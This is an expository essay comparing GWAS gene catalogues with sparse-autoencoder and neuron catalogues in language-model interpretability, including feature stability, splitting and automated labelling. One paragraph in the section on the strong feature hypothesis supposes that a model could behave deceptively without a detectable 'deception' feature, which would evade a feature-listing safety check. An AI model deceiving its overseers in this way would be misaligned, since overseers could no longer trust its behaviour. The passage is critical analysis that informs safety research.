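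Researchers often guess that the nearest gene is responsible. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) applied a machine-learning model to 100,526 studies, and it chose the nearest gene in 81.2% of cases. They think this is partly real biology and partly a bias in the model. In *Prioritization of causal genes from genome-wide association studies by Bayesian data integration*, Mousavi, Arvanitis and colleagues (2025) studied the heart's electrical activity and had evidence other than distance for only 46 of 226 regions.

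Another approach is to look for variants associated with a change in a gene's activity and check whether they coincide with a GWAS signal. Wenz, Dudek and colleagues (2025), in *Expanded Chromatin Accessibility Mapping Explains Genetic Variation Associated with Complex Traits*, report that they do at roughly 40 to 60% of the loci researchers have examined. When they combined ten kinds of data for blood fats, about 20% of signals still had no statistical link to a proposed mechanism. Such a link is weak evidence on its own. When Tsepilov and colleagues tested this approach against genes with well-established roles, it found only 21.8% of them, and 65.1% of the genes it picked were wrong.

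The direction of an effect can be just as hard to settle. One variant near the gene *IKZF3* lowers the gene's activity and raises the risk of multiple sclerosis, but Spain and Barrett describe a second variant that raises the gene's activity and does not affect risk. One form of the gene *APOE* is linked to a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease and a lower risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Someone who knew only that *APOE* is linked to both diseases could not say whether a drug should increase or reduce its effects.

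Geneticists have made slow progress on these questions. The share of genes that Tsepilov and colleagues had to assign without evidence from an altered protein or molecular measurements fell from 49% in 2015 to 26% in 2024. Yet *Functional Annotation of Alzheimer’s Disease-Associated SNPs Based on Three-Dimensional Chromatin Structure* (2026) describes the precise mechanisms of the vast majority of associated regions as unknown.

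### FTO and the wrong gene

In 2007 Timothy Frayling and colleagues reported that a group of common variants was associated with higher body weight. People with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kilograms more on average than people with none. Many other teams reproduced the finding. The variants lay in a part of the gene *FTO* that does not code for protein, and people soon began calling *FTO* an obesity gene.

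Experiments seemed to confirm this, since mice without the gene were thin and mice with extra copies were fat. Both results were correct, but neither experiment tested whether the human variants acted through *FTO*. In 2014 Scott Smemo and colleagues found that the stretch of DNA with the variants physically contacts another gene, *IRX3*, about half a million letters away. Variation in that stretch was associated with the activity of *IRX3* in human brain tissue, but not with that of *FTO*.

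Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues worked out a more detailed mechanism in 2015. A change from T to C at one position breaks a site where the protein ARID5B attaches. ARID5B normally suppresses *IRX3* and a neighbouring gene, *IRX5*. When it can't attach, both genes become more active, and young fat cells develop into cells that store energy instead of burning it as heat. When the researchers changed the C back to a T in cells from people with the risk version, the activity of both genes fell and the cells burned more energy.

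Do and colleagues cite this as a case where getting from the association to a mechanism took almost ten years, and they say the mechanism accounts for the signal "at least in part". *IRX3* also acts in the brain, and researchers still disagree about how much that contributes to the effect on weight. The original entry was correct throughout, but many researchers studied the wrong gene because the entry was labelled with the name of the gene the variants sat in.

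### Height and polygenic scores

Height has the most complete catalogue of genetic associations of any trait. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent associations. They concluded that, for people of European ancestry, these captured nearly all of the effect that common variants have on height. The associations fell into 7,209 segments covering about a fifth of the genome.

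The 12,111 variants account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* compares this with a total heritability of about 80%, the share of the variation associated with genetic differences of any kind. Rare variants may account for much of the difference. The paper also reports that nobody has identified the causal variant or gene at most of the locations GWAS have found. The height catalogue is thus close to complete for one kind of variant but does not explain how people grow tall.

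It is nevertheless good at prediction. A polygenic score adds up the effects of many variants:

score = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ

Each g is the number of copies a person has of one variant, and each b is the effect that a GWAS estimated for each copy. If b is +0.3 cm for one variant and −0.2 cm for another, someone with two copies of the first and one copy of the second gets 0.4 cm from the pair. Calculating the sum doesn't require knowing what any variant does, and a marker with no effect of its own predicts almost as well as the causal variant near it. For some cancers, the combined effect of many variants may be large enough to help doctors decide whom to screen more often, according to Do and colleagues.

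The lack of a mechanism matters when conditions change. Yengo and colleagues found that their 12,111 variants accounted for only about 10 to 20% of the variation in height among people of other ancestries. The same regions of the genome mattered, and the effects were similar in size. The differences were mainly in how common the variants were and how closely the markers were correlated with nearby causal variants. A marker that nearly always accompanies a causal variant in Europe may often appear without it elsewhere, and the score then counts an effect that is not there. A score also can't be used to answer the what-if questions that Woodward requires an explanation to answer. For example, editing a marker that has no effect on height in an embryo would change the score but not the child's height.

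### The omnigenic model

Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard offered an explanation in 2017 for why so many variants affect a single trait. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants, spread over most of the genome, affect height. In their omnigenic model, a small number of core genes affect a trait directly. Genes also regulate each other, through networks so dense that almost any gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects the core genes. These peripheral genes far outnumber the core genes, so most of the heritability comes from them.

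A later version of the model, by Xuanyao Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), makes the argument mathematical. Suppose a trait is a weighted sum of the activities x of m core genes, with weights c. Its genetic variance is then

Var = Σⱼ cⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ cⱼcₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum has m terms and the second has m(m − 1), so with 100 core genes the first has 100 terms and the second has 9,900. A variant that changes one core gene adds mainly to the first sum, while a variant in a peripheral gene that pushes many core genes in the same useful direction adds to the second. Because the second sum has so many more terms, even very weak effects of this kind can account for most of the total.

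If the model is right, larger studies will mostly add peripheral genes to the list. Each addition would be correct but would reveal little about that particular trait, because the same gene would turn up for many others. The current totals are consistent with this. Tsepilov and colleagues link 77.9% of all protein-coding genes to at least one trait. Of the genes they link to any disease, 64% are linked to two or more, and one, *CDKN2B*, is linked to 148.

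Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that the totals fit equally well with an older, simpler theory in which many genes have small effects and none has a special status. They also thought the idea of a core gene was too vague, and that one diagnosis may cover several diseases with different causes. The core-gene model is hard to test directly because the effects of one gene on distant genes are mostly too weak to measure.

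The best evidence for core genes comes from simpler traits. In 2021 Nasa Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues studied blood levels of three molecules whose biology was already well known. For urate, a waste product, many of the strongest signals lay near genes for proteins that carry urate through the kidney. These signals were informative about mechanism, though the researchers could recognise this only because they already knew how the body handles urate. Most of the heritability, however, came from thousands of weak signals across the genome. The study supports a division between informative and uninformative entries, at least for molecular traits, but it does not support the claim that regulatory networks cause that division.

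### ENCODE and the meaning of "functional"

Counting the working parts of the genome led to a dispute about the definition of "function". In September 2012 the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project reported that it had assigned "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". News reports announced the end of "junk DNA", the idea that most of the genome does nothing useful.

The figure depended on ENCODE's definition of functional, which included any stretch of DNA that showed a reproducible biochemical signature in at least one type of cell. Being copied into RNA was the easiest way to qualify, and about 62% of the genome met that criterion. Stricter criteria gave much smaller figures. For example, the proteins that regulate genes attached to only about 8% of the genome in the project's experiments.

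Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that biochemical activity is not the same as function. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. They argued that if a stretch of DNA does something useful, harmful mutations in it should disappear over the generations, and that by this test less than about 10% of the genome is functional. ENCODE's defenders answered that comparisons between species can miss functions that evolved recently. In 2014 several of the project's leaders published a more cautious account, accepting that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence give different estimates of how much of the genome is functional.

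Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, thought the project lacked a control. He proposed putting a million letters of random DNA into a cell and measuring how much of it would look functional. Brendan Camellato and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with about 100,000 letters of human DNA written backwards, which destroys its meaning but keeps its overall composition. Yeast cells copied much of it into RNA, while mouse stem cells left it mostly inactive. How active meaningless DNA is therefore depends on the cell, and a count of active stretches is hard to interpret without measuring that baseline.

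Both sides accepted ENCODE's measurements but disagreed about whether to count 80% of the genome as functional or less than 10%. More data of the same kind could not have settled the disagreement. The maps were useful whichever total was right, because researchers could look up whether a variant lay in a stretch of DNA that was active in a given cell type.

### Narrowing a signal down to a cause

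Geneticists now have several ways to get from a signal towards a mechanism. Fine-mapping is the statistical one. It compares how well each variant in a region would explain the data if it were the cause. This gives each variant a Bayes factor, BF, which measures the strength of the evidence for it. If exactly one variant in the region is causal, all the variants are in the data and each is equally likely beforehand, then the probability that variant i is the cause is

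Pᵢ = BFᵢ / (BF₁ + BF₂ + … + BFₙ)

Suppose three variants have Bayes factors of 900, 80 and 20. Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A 95% credible set is the smallest group of variants with at least a 95% probability of containing the cause, so here it consists of the first two. Spain and Barrett note that some credible sets have one member and others have hundreds. If two variants always occur together in a population, studying more people from it will not distinguish their effects. Tsepilov and colleagues found a variant with at least a 0.9 probability of being the cause for just under a quarter of their distinct lead variants. Open Targets, the research partnership behind their data, listed 1,446,959 credible sets from GWAS in March 2026.

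Fine-mapping can at best identify the causal variant. To test whether a variant has any effect, researchers can use a reporter assay, in which they attach a short piece of DNA containing the variant to a gene whose output is easy to measure, put it into cells and compare the output of the variant's two versions. In 2016 Ryan Tewhey and colleagues tested 32,373 variants and found 842 whose two versions gave different output. Most of the others were presumably neighbours of a causal variant, although some may act only in other types of cell. The assay takes the DNA out of its normal place in the genome, so it does not show which gene a variant acts on.

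CRISPR, a tool for cutting or silencing DNA at a chosen place, fills that gap. Researchers silence the stretch of DNA around a variant in its normal place in the genome and record which genes become more or less active. John Morris and colleagues (2023) did this for variants that affect blood traits and identified 124 target genes at 91 places in the genome. This is an intervention, like changing an activation inside a neural network, so it rules out that the stretch and the gene merely vary together. But silencing a whole stretch is cruder than changing one letter, and a change in a gene's activity does not by itself show an effect on a person's health.

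Experiments can't cover every variant in every type of cell, so researchers also train models to predict the results. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, including gene activity in different types of cell. To assess a variant, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without it and compares the predictions. AlphaGenome matched or beat earlier models on nearly all of 26 tests of variant effects. It is less reliable when a variant lies more than about 100,000 letters from the gene it controls, and it does not predict disease. AlphaGenome is also a neural network, so it can predict what a variant does without anyone knowing how it makes the prediction.

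### BCL11A, from association to treatment

The most complete success so far began with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. A single-letter change in one of the genes for adult haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, in which red cells stiffen, block blood vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. Before birth, people make a fetal form that the change does not affect. Doctors had known for decades that the disease is milder in patients who keep making fetal haemoglobin, but they did not know what switches it off in everyone else.

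In 2007 Stephan Menzel and colleagues ran a GWAS of fetal haemoglobin levels in adults and found a signal in *BCL11A*, a gene that nobody had connected with haemoglobin. The following year Vijay Sankaran and colleagues reduced the activity of *BCL11A* in developing human red cells, and fetal haemoglobin rose. This showed that *BCL11A* was the gene responsible and that it suppresses fetal haemoglobin. In 2011 a team that included Sankaran removed the gene from the blood-forming cells of mice with sickle-cell disease and corrected the disease.

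Removing the gene from patients would be risky, because other blood cells and the brain need it. In 2013 Daniel Bauer and colleagues found a way to avoid this risk. The GWAS variants lay in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity, and this enhancer worked in developing red cells but not in the other cells they tested. In 2015 Matthew Canver and colleagues used CRISPR to cut all along the enhancer and found a short stretch where a cut raised fetal haemoglobin almost as much as losing the whole gene.

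The treatment, Casgevy, cuts the DNA at that place. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, edit them in the laboratory and return them after chemotherapy has cleared the old ones. In the main trial, 29 of the 30 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. British regulators approved the treatment in November 2023 and American regulators in December, sixteen years after the GWAS.

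The association was essential because it led researchers to a gene they had no other reason to study. But they needed an intervention to answer each question it left open, and they had advantages that researchers lack for most entries in the GWAS Catalog. They already knew that more fetal haemoglobin would help, and they could grow the right cells in a dish, take those cells out of a patient and put them back.

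### Drug targets with genetic support

Most entries will never get sixteen years of attention, but they may still be useful for choosing which drugs to develop. Only about one in ten drug programmes that reach clinical trials ends in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared programmes whose target gene had a genetic link to the disease with programmes that had none. Their measure was

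relative success = (share approved with genetic support) / (share approved without it)

The result was 2.6. Tsepilov and colleagues got 2.76 with newer data. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the original figure at 2.63, but it fell to 1.52 when they used a broad collection of public trial records. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because the overall success rate was 36% in the broad collection, against 14% before, and a ratio has less room to rise when the starting rate is high. The advantage is therefore well established, but its size depends on which programmes one counts.

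*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that these comparisons look back at drugs that companies had mostly chosen for other reasons, so they do not directly show how much better a company would do by starting from the genetics. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether earlier genetic evidence predicted later approvals and found that it did for diseases caused by a single gene.

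Knowing the right gene makes a large difference. Minikel and colleagues found a relative success of 3.7 for links from single-gene diseases, where the gene is rarely in doubt. For GWAS links, the figure rose with confidence in the choice of gene. The size of a variant's effect hardly mattered. Common variants in the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that helps make cholesterol, affect cholesterol levels only modestly. Yet statins, which block the same enzyme, lower cholesterol powerfully, as Wangler and colleagues point out. A small effect in a GWAS can therefore lead to an important mechanism if someone identifies the gene.

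Longer lists do recover more of the drug targets that were already known. Using data from January 2012, Cao and Moult (*GWAS and drug targets*, 2014) found that GWAS of the relevant disease had identified only 20 of 856 known target genes. Tsepilov and colleagues now count 242 approved target-disease pairs with GWAS support.

But most genes on the lists have not led to a drug. Minikel and colleagues found that two large studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862, and the number of marketed drug mechanisms with genetic support from 5 to 7, out of 12. Marketed drugs target 2 of the 645 new genes, or about 0.3%, compared with 4 of the 19 genes known to cause single-gene forms of diabetes or related conditions. Many of the new genes may have been found too recently to have led to a drug, since the drugs that did start from a genetic finding took 21 years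 on average to reach approval.

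## Whether the counted features are real units

Two laboratories that sequence the same person's DNA will report nearly the same variants, because the sequence exists independently of how it is read. The second premise requires something similar of neural networks. If two researchers catalogued the same network with sparse autoencoders, their lists should largely agree. But the researchers might choose different dictionary sizes or allow different numbers of latents to be active at once. Even with the same choices, their lists could differ because training starts from random values that vary between runs.

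### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary they found three instead, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits in it, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. All four labels could be accurate, but the number of base64 latents rose from one to three although the network was the same.

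Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by David Chanin and colleagues. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general latent may stay inactive. The sparsity penalty can cause this. If the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty for using both latents is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The "lion" latent therefore also represents "starts with L" on that word.

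A researcher who checked only texts that activate the general latent would find "starts with L" a good label. The label fails only on words such as "lion", which start with L but do not activate the latent, so an inactive latent does not show that a word starts with another letter.

### What a larger dictionary adds

If SAEs found a fixed set of features, a large enough dictionary would contain all of them, and splitting would stop. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether this happens. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and also compared two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

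To test for completeness, they used a method they call SAE stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the combined SAE adds it twice. In that case, they can replace the smaller SAE's corresponding latents with the new one instead of adding it.

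Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers were guided by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, latents whose highest similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and latents above that threshold tended to increase it. For the Gemma dictionaries, the threshold was 0.4.

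Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the latents nearest to it in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so it was incomplete. But the other 879 mostly covered information that the smallest SAE already had, so the growth in the count overstates the growth in content.

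Some of these 879 latents resembled several latents from the smaller dictionary, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though the six describe the network better. With ten colours and ten shapes, the number of latents would grow from 20 to 100.

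To find out whether real latents are combinations like these, they trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It represented each of 49,152 latents as a combination of about four meta-latents, drawn from a set of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

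The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that its parts miss. The meta-latents haven't been shown to be the true basic units either, because the researchers also chose the size of their dictionary. Leask and colleagues did not study very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. When they tested how well single latents could pick out known properties of a text, such as its language, no single dictionary size was best for all the datasets.

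### The same recipe with a different seed

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ, because the random seed, which sets the starting values, affects the result of training. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the weights that detect each latent and once using the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

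In Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Two researchers who each had one of the Pythia dictionaries would have about 13,800 entries in common, and their merged list would have about 51,800. Neither would have made a mistake, so it is hard to say whether the model has about 13,800, 32,768 or 51,800 features.

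A list of latents merged from several runs would also keep growing as runs were added. With nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1.3% would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents therefore seem to turn up in nearly every run, while others almost never turn up again.

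Latents found in more runs had better labels on average, but a good label does not reliably show that a latent will recur in other runs. One latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.865 out of 1, but its match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words.

Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of latents recurring between SAEs of the same size, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU dictionaries agree more than TopK ones. They also found that longer training increased agreement, while more latents, or more active latents, reduced it. So the large TopK dictionaries that produce the largest counts are also the least stable. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in Gemma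 Scope from the same seed, which could partly explain similarities between its dictionaries.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. On average, about 75% did, but most latents recurred in nearly all runs or in almost none. How much this instability matters depends on what the unstable latents do.

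Removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they are active. Labels for unstable latents were more often about spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

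Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose a network stores something as a point on a flat map. One run might describe the point by its distances north and east, and another by its distances north-east and south-east. The two runs would have no direction in common but would describe the same map. Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents differ in this way. However, the shared region has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the region still leaves a lot undetermined.

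They also built a new dictionary from latents that recurred across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Counting only recurring latents would give a more defensible total, but every run could share the same errors. For example, if the sparsity penalty favours a latent for "blue square", many runs may find that latent even if the network doesn't use it.

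### How many latents may be active

Researchers usually treat choosing the number of active latents as a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this choice can also make the latents themselves wrong.

They tested this on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. The simplest case had five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE that used two latents per input on average recovered all five features. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 latents per input on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction.

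In an experiment where one feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents for the other features took on a negative amount of it. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a bit of "not Harry Potter" just because the two topics rarely occur together.

Reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, would not reveal this. A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE limited to five active latents learned mixtures and had an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Someone choosing between them by this measure would pick the wrong one. A limit that was too high also produced some mixtures but left many latents correct, while a limit that was too low affected every latent.

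Nobody knows how many latents should be active in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the number from how strongly latents line up with arbitrary activations, since a latent that tracks one feature should line up with few of them. In the Gemma 2 model they tested, latents were also best at detecting known properties of text at the number this method chose. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

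Allowing more latents to be active at once can also make rare latents respond less consistently to texts with the same meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, a rare latent stayed active 64.5% of the time when 32 latents could be active and 49.7% of the time when 128 could, even though reconstruction improved. The size of the dictionary made almost no difference.

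Rare latents dropped out because they were often only just strong enough to be among the k largest, so a small change in wording could push them out. Some of these latents may correctly respond to wording that the paraphrase removed. But Huang and colleagues reduced the losses by adding a training term that keeps latents ranked above their nearest competitors, so at least part of the instability came from the SAE.

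### One variable, many latents

So far, "feature" has meant a single direction, present to some degree or absent. Some properties do not fit this description. For example, the days of the week repeat in a cycle, and some of GPT-2's activations for weekday names form a loop. Researchers call a feature a feature manifold when its values lie along a curve or surface in activation space.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ goes round once in 24 hours. An SAE approximates this with N evenly spaced latents, of which only one can be active at a time. The worst case is a time exactly halfway between two latents, which is 180°/N from the nearest. If the latent's strength is the best possible, the error relative to the length of the original vector is

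error = sin(180°/N)

The worst error is sin 15°, or about 0.26, with 12 latents and sin 1.5°, or about 0.03, with 120. The larger dictionary also has labels as precise as "around 3.20 p.m.", but its 120 entries still describe one variable. If two latents could be active at once, four latents pointing along the positive and negative directions of the two axes would reproduce every time exactly.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the SAEs spread latents around it. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. A latent used for the circle can't be used for another feature, so they next examined when an SAE would do better to represent a common manifold more finely than to find a rare feature.

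They assume that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when it gets n latents. A small β means that extra latents keep helping a little for a long time. If β is smaller than α, the number of features D that an SAE with N latents finds grows as

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so ten times as many latents find only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and the others were either present or absent. The best allocation of 100 million latents still found only 3 million features, because nearly all the latents went to the manifold.

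Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured the frequencies or shapes of all the features in a real network. When they used artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped helping. If real features look like that, the problem could be small. Until someone finds out, 34 million latents could represent 34 million features or far fewer.

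### The strong feature hypothesis

Adding latents makes the most sense if a network's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a single meaning. On this view, known as the strong feature hypothesis, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many properties as directions. Critics of the strong hypothesis, including some SAE researchers, generally accept this weaker claim.

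One objection is that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and "greyhound" could be divided further, so feature splitting has no obvious stopping point. In principle, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every activation in its training data, which would make the reconstruction perfect without improving anyone's understanding of the network.

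A direction can also have a clear function without having a meaning that a person could recognise from the direction alone. Many computer programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so a list of the inputs that make it equal 7 would look arbitrary. A person could label the counter only after understanding the program. If networks contain parts like this, researchers may need to understand the circuits before they can name the features.

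The critics also argue that a network can have knowledge or behavior that is not stored as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because a long search found that it led to better positions. The program stores the choice but may not store the reason. This matters for the proposal to make AI safe by listing every feature of a model and checking for dangerous ones. A model could behave deceptively without having a "deception" feature, so the absence of one from a complete list would not rule out deception.

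These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could be false, but not how much of a real language model works in the ways they describe. For example, a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the model cannot carry out a long chess search within a single step. The experiments on dictionary size and seeds are more direct evidence, but they are stronger evidence that SAEs fail to find unique features than that such features don't exist.

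The usual reply is that units can be useful without being unique. A country can be divided by river basin, postcode or electoral district, and each division is right for some purposes. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs, which they regard as a useful way to divide up activation space. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

This is a good defence of using SAEs, particularly to find one example of something or to steer a model. But it doesn't justify the counts, because the number of postcodes in a country depends on the postal system as well as the country. Similarly, all 16 million latents in a dictionary for GPT-4 could be useful even if GPT-4 doesn't contain 16 million things to find.

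### A network's own neurons

Some researchers would avoid the problem by counting neurons, which are already part of the network. This requires no choice of dictionary size, seed or sparsity setting, and it introduces no reconstruction error. Two researchers with the same weights will count the same neurons.

Researchers stopped treating neurons as the units of analysis partly because so many looked polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap respond by looking at neurons' outputs. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, its effect may be simple even when the inputs that activate it are varied. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time.

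Another objection was that layers might represent the same concept in different ways, which would make it hard to relate their neurons to each other. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had also worried that facts were spread over too many neurons to interpret. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

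Sparsity had been one of the main advantages of SAEs, since an explanation with fewer parts is easier to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. If this holds widely, a researcher who wants a short circuit has less reason to train an SAE and accept the choices that come with it.

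Although a model has a fixed number of neurons, counting them has other problems. A neuron catalogue omits the attention blocks. Several neurons could also jointly represent one circular variable, as several latents can. Bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. When inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by at most 2.9%, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

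Something like feature splitting also happens when the network itself grows. Cammarata trained versions of a vision network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Features can split between two dictionaries without any change to the network, but here the networks themselves differ. Even so, a larger number of neurons may reflect finer divisions of the same subject.

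The hardest thing to count is how many jobs a neuron has. Cammarata describes neurons that expand from one use to related ones, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and often detects that the word "boat" is about to come next. He says his estimate of how many neurons have one main job depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he regards as one thing. Two researchers would agree that the Titanic neuron is one neuron, but one might list a single job for it and the other three. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact number, and is more interested in why several things share a neuron.

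## What a label says about a neuron or feature

Two possible labels for the Titanic neuron, "the Titanic" and "voyages and steam engines", predict different activations. The first of the four premises is that the labels in a catalogue are accurate. A person can check this for a few neurons, but for hundreds of thousands, researchers have language models both write and grade the labels.

### A score for every label

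The usual method comes from OpenAI's labelling of GPT-2 XL. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, began by collecting the passages of text on which each neuron was most active. GPT-4 received some of these passages as lists of tokens, each with the neuron's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then received only the label and some passages, without the activations, and predicted the activation on every token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions, s, and the actual activations, a:

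r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

The sums run over the tokens t, and s̄ and ā are averages. Suppose a passage has four tokens, with predicted activations of 0, 0, 10 and 10 and actual activations of 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is then about 0.58. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8 on the company's own test. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting.

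Scores have since risen a good deal. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research laboratory Transluce, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. They improved scores most by writing many candidate labels and keeping the highest-scoring one. For one neuron, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. Most of the low-scoring labels were vague phrases about technical language, while the best listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The published catalogue used the best of 25 candidates and cost about five cents a neuron.

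On 100 random neurons, Transluce's labels scored 0.61 on average. A human expert, who could revise each label to raise its score, averaged 0.55. The average in 2023 was 0.151, but better labels account for only part of the rise. Transluce had also trained the model that predicts activations from labels, and when an ordinary model replaced it, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The labelled network and the texts also differed from those used in 2023. By this measure, models can now label neurons about as well as a person who spends a few minutes on each. But the measure depends mostly on a neuron's strongest activations, because Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 of the passages that activated the neuron most and only five random ones.

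### Why strong examples mislead

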